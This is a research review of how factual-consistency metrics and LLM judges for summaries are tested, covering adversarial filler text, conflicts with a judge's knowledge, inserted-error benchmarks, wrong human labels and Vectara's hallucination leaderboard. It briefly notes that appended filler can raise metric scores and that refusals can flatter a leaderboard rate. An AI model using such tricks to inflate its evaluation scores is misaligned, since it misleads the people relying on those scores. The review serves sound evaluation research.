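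One objection is that no classifier was trained on summaries ending in "The document discusses", so its behaviour on them is weak evidence of its normal reliability. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present these metrics as suitable for any pair of source and summary, which leaves it unclear what would count as unfamiliar input. The wording also came from real summaries that the metrics had scored highly. The objection still has some force for a developer who scores ordinary summaries from one fixed model, since these seldom end in a sentence fragment, but much less when the writer of the summaries, human or machine, could benefit from a high score.

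### When the source contradicts the judge's knowledge

An LLM judge has a different weakness. It has learned a great deal about the world in training, and this knowledge can affect its verdict on a source that says something else. To measure this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia in which each true claim has a false version and an article altered to support it. They gave the judge both kinds of article, each with a supported and an unsupported claim:

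| Source | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported summary scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual article | True claim | False claim | 0.2% |
| Altered article | False claim | True claim | 3.1% |

This mistake was about 15 times as common with the altered articles, but still rare. The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed significantly, which makes it harder to choose a threshold that works for both original and altered articles. This matters when the source is fiction, reports recently changed facts or contains misinformation.

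GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and later work shows large differences between judges. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models whether an answer matched a given reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one and asked again. A judge that followed its instructions would now accept answers that matched the wrong reference. The table gives accuracy in per cent on science questions, with a random replacement of the same type, such as one person for another. This was the hardest condition for most judges, and guessing would score 50%.

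| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

In most of the mistakes, the judge rejected an answer that matched the incorrect reference. The drop almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that agreed with what the judge had learned, so the judges could do the task and failed only when the reference conflicted with that learning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove it, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of their four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost far less than the ordinary one. These results come from question answering, where a judge can often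 recall the true answer, but it has less to recall when checking a summary of an unfamiliar document.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, compared newer judges with human ratings. They had nine language models turn database entries about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some entries were true, some fictional and some counterfactual, with the wrong person or date. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge Kimi K3 rated sentences from true entries 0.35 points higher than people did, and sentences from counterfactual entries 0.16 points higher. The gap between its ratings and the human ones was therefore 0.19 points larger for true entries.

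That difference is small on a 5-point scale but large compared with the effect under study. Kimi K3 rated the nine models 0.05 points less faithful to counterfactual entries than to true ones. Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, put the difference at 0.18 points, which would have suggested that the models often replace what they read with what they remember. DeepSeek's rating was within one point of the human rating for 81% of the sentences in the main sample, so its overall agreement with people did not reveal the bias. The cause of the bias is uncertain. Kochelka and colleagues found that the judges could not reliably tell which entries were counterfactual and did not penalise sentences they considered false more than people did.

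### Tests built from inserted errors

Other researchers start from a correct text and add errors. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) set out five conditions for a sound metric. The score it gives a summary should lie between its scores for a random summary and a correct one, and should fall as errors accumulate. This should hold for different types of error and different kinds of text, and the metric should agree with human judgment.

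Researchers inserted one to three errors into human-written summaries of news articles and chat conversations and tested ten metrics. One of them, ROUGE-1, counts words shared with another text. On XSum, when the errors involved something other than names, the average ROUGE-1 score should have fallen but rose from 10.61 for the original summaries to 10.92 for those with three errors. ROUGE-L also rose. Changing "increased" to "decreased" can reverse the meaning of a sentence while leaving the number of shared words the same.

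Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, designed their edits around a classifier's known mistakes. They read 140 examples that FactCC had misjudged and wrote rules to imitate four common causes:

- replacing a verb or adjective with its opposite
- changing a number or date
- replacing or shortening a name
- deleting a clause or phrase, which leaves the summary consistent

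The AdvFact benchmark applies the rules to six sets of sentences, producing 24 test sets. Every example with an opposite is inconsistent, so accuracy on these examples equals sensitivity. On sentences from FactCC's own test set, none of the six classifiers detected half of the opposites. FactCC detected 13%, although its accuracy on the unedited sentences was 86%. Its accuracy on the edited names was 87%, which reflects its training on swapped names.

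In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) used people instead of rules to edit the summaries. Each of the 889 pairs consists of a human-written CNN/DailyMail summary and a copy in which an annotator made one small change. The instructions specified one of seven types of error for 693 pairs and let annotators introduce any error they liked for the other 196.

Pairs allow two different measurements. One is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the edited summary the lower score. The other is AUC, which compares summaries of different articles as well. The table gives both for the 693 pairs:

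| Metric | Edited summary scored lower | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 0.601 |
| DAE | 87.9% | 0.637 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 0.715 |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 0.559 |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 0.572 |

BARTScore, the probability that a summarisation model assigns to a summary, was the best at ranking pairs but weak by AUC. Suppose a metric gives one correct summary 0.90 and its edited version 0.85, and gives another pair 0.40 and 0.35. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold that catches the error at 0.85 also rejects the correct summary at 0.40. A metric can therefore score every edited summary below its original and still be of little use for deciding which outputs to pass.

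Errors that annotators chose freely were often subtler. In one article, thieves entered a vault through an elevator shaft that several businesses shared. When one annotator changed "communal elevator shaft" to "communal staircase", nine of the twelve metrics gave the edited version a lower score. Only four did so when another annotator changed "communal" to "private". Across all the freely chosen errors, FactCC ranked 48.0% of pairs correctly, no better than chance.

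### Why the tests disagree about LLM judges

Ramprasad and Wallace found the LLM judge the most reliable of their six metrics, whereas *Can We Trust the Judges?* ranks LLM judges below pipelines that check an answer claim by claim. The latter paper's test uses 100 questions, each with five versions of the answer. The first version is a correct paraphrase, and a language model adds more errors in each of the next four. For a question about American independence, the second version dates the Declaration of Independence to August, and by the fifth the colonies have broken away from Spain.

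The linear correlation between score and level was weaker for the six judges (−0.62 to −0.74) than for the pipelines. It was −0.82 and −0.83 for the two pipelines that combine a language model with an NLI model, and −0.87 for RAGAS, a widely used pipeline that ran on GPT-4o-mini.

Ramprasad and Wallace also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, so the same model was behind the most robust metric in their study and the best pipeline in the other. The judges in that other study were open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each answer one whole number from 1 to 5, whereas the pipelines split it into claims and calculated how many were correct. The comparison between judges and pipelines therefore reflects the scoring method as well as the models.

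The test also favours methods that count errors. By the fifth level, only about 20% of the facts the program could change are still correct, and the RAGAS score falls from 1 to about 0.2. A perfect classifier that fails an answer for a single unsupported statement would score the five versions 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. These scores have a correlation of −0.71 with the level, which is inside the range of the judges. A low result can therefore mean that a method misses errors, or that it does not distinguish between one error and ten. Missing errors is the more serious fault, and at least one judge had it. Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade answers, often marked down correct answers and let errors pass.

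The two studies also test different abilities. *Can We Trust the Judges?* contains no harmless edits beyond the first paraphrase, and Ramprasad and Wallace did not measure how scores change as errors accumulate. The later study notes that a metric can track accumulating errors accurately and still give a higher score when someone appends filler. A developer comparing drafts with many errors has reason to prefer a pipeline that counts claims. For resistance to filler and rewording, the evidence favours a judge, preferably one that also does well when the source contradicts common knowledge.

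### Inserted errors are still artificial

A test made of inserted errors can have the same flaw as training data made that way, since both may differ from the mistakes models actually make. Chen and colleagues provide the clearest example. They trained one version of FactCC on half of its original data and another on the same data plus 34,912 examples made with their own four rules. The table gives accuracy in per cent on sentences that summarisation models wrote, and on the same kind of sentences after a word had been replaced with its opposite:

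| Source of the sentences | Model-written: without extra data | Model-written: with extra data | Opposites: without extra data | Opposites: with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's test set | 88.3 | 88.1 | 9.0 | 80.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail | 82.7 | 85.3 | 16.0 | 80.0 |
| A CNN/DailyMail ranking dataset | 90.1 | 91.4 | 13.2 | 79.8 |
| Maynez and colleagues, XSum | 65.4 | 69.9 | 46.8 | 81.0 |

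Testing only on inserted errors would have overstated the benefit of the extra training. The training improved sensitivity to opposites by 34 to 71 points, but it changed accuracy on the models' own sentences by less than 5 points and did not improve accuracy on FactCC's test set.

*GO FIGURE* found a similar problem with FEQA, a question-answering metric. FEQA seemed to work well on XSum, where its average score fell from 27.9 for correct summaries to 15.8 for summaries with three wrong names inserted. But when Gabriel and colleagues labelled the errors in 250 XSum summaries written by a T5 model, the correlation between FEQA's scores and the amount of error was 0.04. For a working metric, it would be clearly negative. The best of the ten metrics reached only −0.17. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the test with inserted errors compared averages over hundreds of summaries, which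 hide most of the noise in individual scores. Metrics that failed on inserted errors generally failed on real ones too, so such a test is more useful for ruling out bad metrics than for confirming that a metric works.

Inserted errors can be harder to detect than real ones. Most metrics had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.70 on BUMP, where people wrote the errors, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 on model-written CNN/DailyMail summaries. Ma and colleagues also found that a BART summariser gave the edited summaries lower probabilities than its own output, which suggests it would rarely write them. The metrics also ranked differently on the two kinds of errors. QuestEval ranked high on most of the human-written errors but last on the model-written ones.

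The corrected summaries in Ramprasad and Wallace's study largely avoid this problem, because a language model made the errors and people only removed them. But annotators may overlook an error, which then stays in both versions, or "correct" a statement that the source supports, in which case a metric that rightly keeps its score the same will appear to have failed.

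## ClearFacts: errors in the human labels

Every test on real outputs described so far treats the human labels as correct. If a label is wrong, a classifier's correct verdict counts as a mistake. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong labels in 14 public datasets. Eleven come from LLM-AggreFact. The other three cover scientific claims (SciFact), claims that combine facts from several articles (Hover), and claims about tables and other complex material (CoverBench).

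### Finding the suspect labels

The researchers first had a language model discard statements that nobody could check on their own, such as "He supported moving cameras from current locations." They also removed statements copied from the source. This left a sample of 1,749 examples, about half of them labelled as supported. Each took around four minutes to check by hand, so the researchers narrowed them down:

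1. Four language models, including o3-mini and GPT-4o, judged every example and explained their reasoning. In 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini graded this reasoning with three separate prompts. They asked whether the reasoning covered the whole statement, whether it led to the verdict and whether each step was sound. Only 344 examples passed all three checks.
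3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

If both readers found the model's reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they treated the human label as wrong. If both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, they treated the model as wrong. The remaining cases counted as ambiguous, after a second look at those where the readers had disagreed.

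Among the examples where a model contradicted the label and gave convincing reasons, Seo and colleagues found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all 1,749 examples), 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%) and 68 model errors. The model was therefore clearly wrong in only about one in five of these cases. They put the ambiguous examples in a set called GrayFacts and the other 1,590, with the wrong labels corrected, in ClearFacts.

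They warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the full datasets, because they filtered and balanced their sample. Even for the sample, the figure may be too low, since nobody reread the examples where all four models agreed with the label.

### Scores and rankings after the corrections

The table gives macro F1 in per cent, with ranks among nine models in brackets. It excludes the four models that flagged the examples.

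| Model | Before corrections | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place because it gained about 8 points while the larger models gained 10 to 13. But the selection method favoured general language models. The researchers corrected or removed an example only if at least one of four such models had disagreed with its label. Other language models probably disagreed with many of the same labels, so these changes would raise their scores too. Any wrong label that matched all four models' answers is still in ClearFacts.

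How the examples were selected also helps explain the results on GrayFacts, where o1 did worse than the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B and both did far worse than guessing. GrayFacts contains only examples whose original label a strong model had contradicted, and models are scored against those original labels. Seo and colleagues suggest another cause, that the source datasets treat ambiguous cases differently.

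MiniCheck also had a weakness that label errors do not explain. The best result on ClearFacts, 88.7%, came from o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt. Most of the gap between MiniCheck and o1 came from the two datasets that require complex reasoning. MiniCheck scored 59.3% on CoverBench and 74.9% on Hover, compared with 75.1% and 85.3% for o1. Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ANLI, and it scored about the same as MiniCheck on both. Adding 25,200 synthetic training examples that link facts from several Wikipedia articles raised the Llama model's score from 58.5% to 66.0% on CoverBench and from 75.6% to 81.0% on Hover.

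### Where readers disagree

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by the main source of doubt:

| Source of doubt | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete context | 37.7% | The source calls a fashion photographer "Richardson", and the statement calls him "Terry Richardson". |
| Vague wording | 29.6% | A betting company says of a tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The statement says it apologised. |
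| Background knowledge | 20.1% | A reader has to know that "United" and "Red Devils" are the same football club. |
| Numerical precision | 10.1% | The source gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the statement says "around 198 pounds". |

Most of these cases depend on how much a reader may infer. Seo and colleagues prompted their models to accept a statement if the document "strongly implied" it. The guidelines for TRIVIA+, the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, are more specific. Annotators may accept paraphrases and calculations and look up general terms, but may not use outside knowledge about particular people, dates or events. An answer that calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar therefore fails if the article doesn't give his job title. "Terry Richardson" would probably fail too. Some benchmarks keep doubtful cases separate, as FaithBench does with its "questionable"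 label.

Labels can also measure the wrong thing. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines question-answering benchmarks that are meant to measure factuality. Where the labels instead measure agreement with a reference answer, most of their errors are acceptable answers marked as hallucinations.

Other wrong labels are oversights. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked 500 summaries labelled consistent in an earlier dataset. They had a language model list possible errors, reviewed the list, and found at least one error in 128 of the summaries. Annotators had also missed errors in summaries they had marked as flawed. In one, they noticed that the article didn't mention the "BDO" title the summary said a player had won, but missed that his opponent's nationality wasn't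 in the article either. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, likewise found that annotators miss errors on a first pass. An LLM judge found additional errors but missed some that people had caught.

### Corrections in both directions

Most of the corrections in ClearFacts changed "unsupported" to "supported". Among the CNN/DailyMail summaries, consistent examples rose from 47 to 62 and inconsistent ones fell from 47 to 21, partly because the researchers removed ambiguous cases. Peisakhovsky and colleagues instead changed labels from consistent to inconsistent.

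In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) also rechecked labels, using SummEval and Wang and colleagues' CNN/DailyMail data. They reviewed summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 55 of 63 cases on SummEval and 15 of 21 on the CNN/DailyMail data. Across all the disputed cases, they chose "inconsistent" 73% of the time on SummEval and 83% on the CNN/DailyMail data.

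The procedures probably contributed to this difference. Seo and colleagues used models to search for support, and readers then judged whether the reasoning held up. The other two studies used models to search for unsupported content and then showed people the results. Readers who see a good argument for one verdict may be more likely to accept that verdict, so corrected labels can also be biased.

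Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (*Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 2024) reduced this risk by hiding both the original labels and the models' verdicts from their two experts. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets in *TRUE*, and the experts judged those where a group of language models disagreed with the label. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The rate was 16.9% for the XSum summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues, which researchers have used to train and test many classifiers.

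The corrections raised GPT-4's AUC from 0.81 to 0.93 but lowered a DeBERTa classifier's from 0.84 to 0.80, and the classifier fell from second to eighth among nine models. It had trained on other examples from the same datasets, so it had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes. But here too, the experts saw only examples on which the language models disagreed with the label, so each correction favoured the models' combined answer.

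### How often annotators agree

Agreement varies widely between projects. On the scale used earlier, 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance:

| Material | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four *TRUE* datasets | Crowd workers with little screening | 0.07 |
| Disputed examples from the same datasets | Two experts, before discussion | 0.49 |
| The same disputed examples | Two experts, after discussion | 0.85 |
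| *CLIFF*, XSum summaries | Two experts | 0.35 |
| *CLIFF*, CNN/DailyMail summaries | Two experts | 0.45 |
| TRIVIA+ | Trained annotators | 0.46 |
| XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues | Three trained annotators | 0.80 |

Combining more labels helps up to a point. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) collected 14 crowd labels for each of 140 summary sentences. They combined labels from different numbers of workers, giving more weight to reliable workers, and compared the results with labels from their own laboratory. Agreement was substantial with three workers and levelled off at 0.74 with nine.

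High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. Maynez and colleagues' annotators had an agreement of 0.80, yet Nahum and colleagues judged about a sixth of the sampled labels wrong. Tang and colleagues had to resolve conflicting labels for 100 summaries when they built AggreFact, and 98 of those summaries had different labels in Maynez and colleagues' dataset and in FRANK. Annotators with the same training can agree closely on a convention that annotators on another project don't follow.

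### TRIVIA+ and the effect of noisy labels

Long sources make labelling even harder. TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied passages. The passages average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and the longest has 94,000. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected two to six labels per sentence.

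Deliberate errors were again much easier to detect than natural ones. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B classifier had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, whose creators had prompted a language model to write wrong answers, but only 0.663 on the natural errors in TRIVIA+. All the detectors did worse when the context exceeded 5,000 characters. Mistral's F1 fell from 0.725 on short contexts to 0.504 on long ones, and an LLM judge's fell from 0.712 to 0.621. Some of this decline may come from the measure, because F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer, and about 28% of answers with long contexts were inconsistent, compared with 40% of those with short ones.

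Chen and colleagues also released four noisy versions of the labels. Two of them replace 15% of the final labels with ones from annotators who had disagreed, and a third flips 15% at random. The fourth uses an LLM judge's verdicts, which match the final labels only 74.9% of the time. The table gives the measured accuracy of two detectors, in per cent, against each version:

| Test labels | LLM judge with three examples | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
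|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| All dissenting labels from selected annotators | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Dissenting labels chosen at random | 68.4 | 66.5 |
| Random flips | 65.6 | 60.5 |
| LLM judge's verdicts | 93.0 | 68.5 |

The judge appears 19 points better when a very similar judge supplies the labels. Dissenting human labels lowered the measured accuracy less than random flips did. Chen and colleagues suggest that people disagree mostly about hard examples, where the detectors already make many mistakes.

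Noise in the training labels had a smaller effect. It lowered Mistral's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, and random noise lowered it about as much as realistic noise did. Label noise made little difference to judges that had only a few labelled examples in their prompts.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Suppose a perfect classifier judges 1,000 examples, 70 of which have the wrong label. It agrees with the other 930, so its measured accuracy is 93%. More generally, if a classifier's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, then

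measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

For the judge in the table above, *a* is 0.738 and *e* is 0.15. The formula predicts 66.7%, close to the 65.6% that Chen and colleagues measured.

Random label errors reduce the difference between two classifiers but do not, on average, change their order. Errors that a classifier shares with the annotators can change it. In this invented example, the second classifier reproduces 50 of the 70 wrong labels:

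| | Perfect classifier | Classifier that shares mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with correct labels, out of 930 | 930 | 900 |
| Agrees with wrong labels, out of 70 | 0 | 50 |
| Measured accuracy | 93% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 92% |

A lead of two points near the ceiling can therefore belong to the worse classifier.

Label errors can lower the maximum balanced accuracy much further when inconsistent outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are inconsistent, and annotators mislabel 7% of both kinds. They then label 93 flawed summaries and 63 sound ones "inconsistent". A perfect classifier flags only 93 of those 156, so its measured sensitivity is 60% and its balanced accuracy is 79%. About 10% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries in LLM-AggreFact are labelled inconsistent, and the best classifiers reach a balanced accuracy of around 70% on that set. Label errors may explain some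 of the shortfall, although nobody has measured the error rate for the whole set.

### Why near-chance results are different

Wrong labels cannot explain every low score. In a balanced test set with random label errors, about 48% of the labels would have to be wrong for a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% to score 51%.

Comparing classifiers on the same labels is a better check because it requires no estimate of the error rate. On AggreFact's XSum summaries from early Transformers, SummaC-ZS did barely better than chance, while the ChatGPT prompt that asks for a star rating reached 70.6%. The prompt could hardly have done so well if the labels were bad enough to reduce a good classifier to chance. Laban and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence method also did much better than FactCC on FactCC's own test set, so the labels there do not explain FactCC's lower score.

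When all classifiers score low on a dataset, the labels are more likely to be the cause. On ExpertQA, for example, all the leading systems score close to 60%. On the 86 ExpertQA examples in ClearFacts, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had a macro F1 of 78.8%, and o1, given worked examples, had 79.4%. The two sets are not directly comparable, because Seo and colleagues' first filter removes many ExpertQA statements. In a trial on 100 statements, it rejected 63 as impossible to check on their own. The higher scores on ClearFacts still suggest that unclear statements and doubtful labels cause much of the difficulty with ExpertQA.

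## Vectara's leaderboard: ranking models by a classifier's verdicts

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents, has run its Hallucination Leaderboard since 2023. The leaderboard ranks language models without human labels. Each model summarises the same set of texts, and Vectara runs its own classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), on the summaries. A model's published "hallucination rate" is the share of its summaries that HHEM flags as factually inconsistent.

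### From a summary to a published rate

Vectara calculates the rate in three steps:

1. The model gets each text with the same prompt, which asks for a concise summary based only on the passage. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, and limits the summary to a fifth of the text's length.
2. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated.
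3. Vectara divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of texts the model summarised.

A model may decline to summarise a text, and these refusals don't count towards its rate. Because a model could look better by refusing the hardest texts, Vectara also publishes the share of texts each model summarised.

The original dataset had about 1,000 articles, half of them shorter than about 217 words. By August 2025, according to Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the leading models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 0.9%. With 1,000 articles, that difference is three summaries.

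In November 2025 Vectara introduced a new dataset because the top models had become too hard to tell apart. It has 7,731 texts from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some of them 32,000 tokens long. About half are complex texts, such as a passage from an electronic device's reference manual. Vectara keeps the dataset private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the texts but also prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's verdicts.

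Hallucination rates on the new dataset were much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as a far more capable model, had 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%.

Rates also rose with the length and complexity of the text, as Vectara had expected. But classifiers also tend to become less accurate on long texts, as Chen and colleagues found with TRIVIA+, so the higher rates could come from more errors by the models, more false alarms by HHEM, or both. The reasoning models' high rates could likewise arise because these models draw more inferences than the prompt allows, or because they write correct summaries in a style that HHEM rejects more often.

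### The classifier and the company that sells it

The first HHEM was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model. Achiverai's *hallucination evaluation model*, a copy of its model card, reports that HHEM was trained on NLI data and three other datasets of labelled text pairs, and that it had a balanced accuracy of 76.4% on Laban and colleagues' benchmark. Vectara has kept most training details of later versions confidential.

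Anyone can download HHEM-2.1-Open, which has 110 million parameters. The leaderboard runs on a stronger commercial version, which was HHEM-2.3 when Vectara published *Hallucination Detection: Commercial vs Open Source, a Deep Dive*. Vectara says that perhaps the most important difference between the versions is the length of text each can handle effectively. The two studies below tested HHEM-2.1 and older or open versions, so their figures don't apply directly to HHEM-2.3.

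Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard because it sells access to HHEM, and the August 2025 ranking included its own language model, Mockingbird-2-Echo. Its researchers co-wrote both studies that most clearly document HHEM's weaknesses. These findings are more credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults. However, Vectara supplied the texts for FaithBench, so the benchmark is not an independent test of the leaderboard.

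### FaithBench

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had people check some of the leaderboard's most disputed summaries. They chose ten models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, and mostly took the smallest current model in each family. They ran five detectors on these models' summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, TrueTeacher, an NLI model, and two LLM judges built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

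The researchers looked for texts on which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing texts with advertisements, contradictions or a lot of specialised sports vocabulary, they were left with 75 texts and 750 summaries. Some of these texts were written to mislead models. One kind combines facts about two unrelated people in the same profession, so that a model may attribute one person's achievements to the other.

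Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the doubtful words in each summary with one of three labels:

- *Unwanted* content contradicts the text, or is neither in the text nor true.
- *Benign* content is not in the text, but a reader would accept it because it is true or follows from common sense. The sentence that names Merck as the maker of the Ebola vaccine would probably fall here.
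- *Questionable* content is a hallucination to some readers but not to others.

A summary with no marked words counted as consistent, and every other summary received the worst label given to any of its marked words. The annotators first worked alone, and their agreement was as low as 0 in some cases. After they discussed their differences, agreement was 0.75 on the distinction between consistent and unwanted, but lower when the other labels were included.

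Bao and colleagues treated unwanted and questionable summaries as inconsistent, and benign ones as consistent. The table gives a selection of their results in per cent:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.3 | 40.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| AlignScore-large | 52.0 | 36.8 |
| TrueTeacher | 52.9 | 37.6 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 50.1 | 49.2 |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 55.2 | 55.2 |
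| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 56.2 | 39.9 |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | 61.2 | 48.2 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 62.3 | 57.1 |

The best result was 62.3%, and most detectors were within a few points of 50%. The Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck, which had reached 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, did no better than chance. RAGAS, which checks a summary claim by claim, scored 6 points higher than the simple GPT-4o judge, although both used GPT-4o.

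For nine of the thirteen detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were summaries with unwanted hallucinations that the detector judged consistent. Some imbalance is expected, because about 57% of the summaries contain unwanted hallucinations and a detector that guessed at random would make about 57% of its mistakes on them. The MiniCheck models made a larger share of their mistakes by rejecting consistent summaries.

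### How the selection lowers the scores

FaithBench leaves out most of the summaries on which the detectors agreed, and many of those were probably easy. Selecting for disagreement also partly explains the low scores. When five detectors disagree about a summary, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy on it cannot exceed 80%. The selection did not use AlignScore or MiniCheck, but they may also do poorly on the selected summaries.

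A detector that performs at chance on hard cases can still be right most of the time. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 summaries are hard, and a detector judges half of these correctly and 98% of the easy ones:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Inconsistent summaries | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Correct verdicts | 8,820 | 500 | 9,320 |
| Inconsistent summaries flagged | 98 | 250 | 348 |

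In this example, the classifier's accuracy is 93% overall but 50% on the hard cases. Its sensitivity is only 58%, because most of the errors are in hard summaries. FaithBench doesn't show how a model's errors normally divide between easy and hard cases, so nobody can use it to calculate HHEM's accuracy on the whole leaderboard.

### The same detectors on four datasets

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), a team that partly overlaps with the earlier one, compared detectors in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They used FaithBench and three datasets not filtered for disagreement: the summaries by AggreFact's newest systems, the summaries in RAGTruth, and TofuEval's summaries of council meetings. For FaithBench, they used the annotators' majority label and left out the benign and questionable summaries.

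They tested most detectors in two ways. In one, the detector judged the whole summary at once. In the other, Llama 3.3 70B first split the summary into claims, and the detector judged each claim. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for some of the methods:

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
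| HHEM-2.1-Open, claims | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| AlignScore-large, whole | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| AlignScore-large, claims | 73.9 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 65.2 |
| MiniCheck 7B, whole | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| MiniCheck 7B, claims | 74.3 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 60.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt, whole | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini, FACTS prompt, whole | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |

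On whole summaries in FaithBench, AlignScore-large scored almost the same as a program that passes everything. The test has 396 unwanted (inconsistent) summaries and 203 consistent ones. Passing all 599 gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The F1 is 0 for inconsistent summaries and 2 × 203 / (2 × 203 + 396), or 50.6%, for consistent ones, so the macro F1 is 25.3%. AlignScore-large had a balanced accuracy of 50.3% and a macro F1 of 26.1%, about what a classifier would get by flagging two or three of the inconsistent summaries and none of the consistent ones.

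The selection of hard cases cannot fully explain this failure, because AlignScore-large also scored only 52.8% on RAGTruth. Much of the failure seems to come from judging a long text at once. When AlignScore-large judged individual claims instead, its balanced accuracy rose by 12.5 points on FaithBench and 15.1 points on RAGTruth. But splitting the text into claims lowered MiniCheck's score on three of the four datasets and HHEM-2.1-Open's on AggreFact and TofuEval.

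HHEM-2.1-Open did only moderately well on RAGTruth, although Vectara had trained it on RAGTruth's training set. It was better on average than several larger classifiers, but no method in the study, including the LLM judges, averaged 78% or more.

A newer result suggests that Vectara's detector still misses many errors. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a results table dated March 2026, gives it a precision of 100% but a sensitivity of only 26.9% on a related dataset, so it passed about 73% of the flawed answers. The best method in the table, RT4CHART, caught 71.8% with a precision of 84.5%. Wizwand collects results from other sources, and its table doesn't identify which version of the detector was tested.

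### FaithJudge

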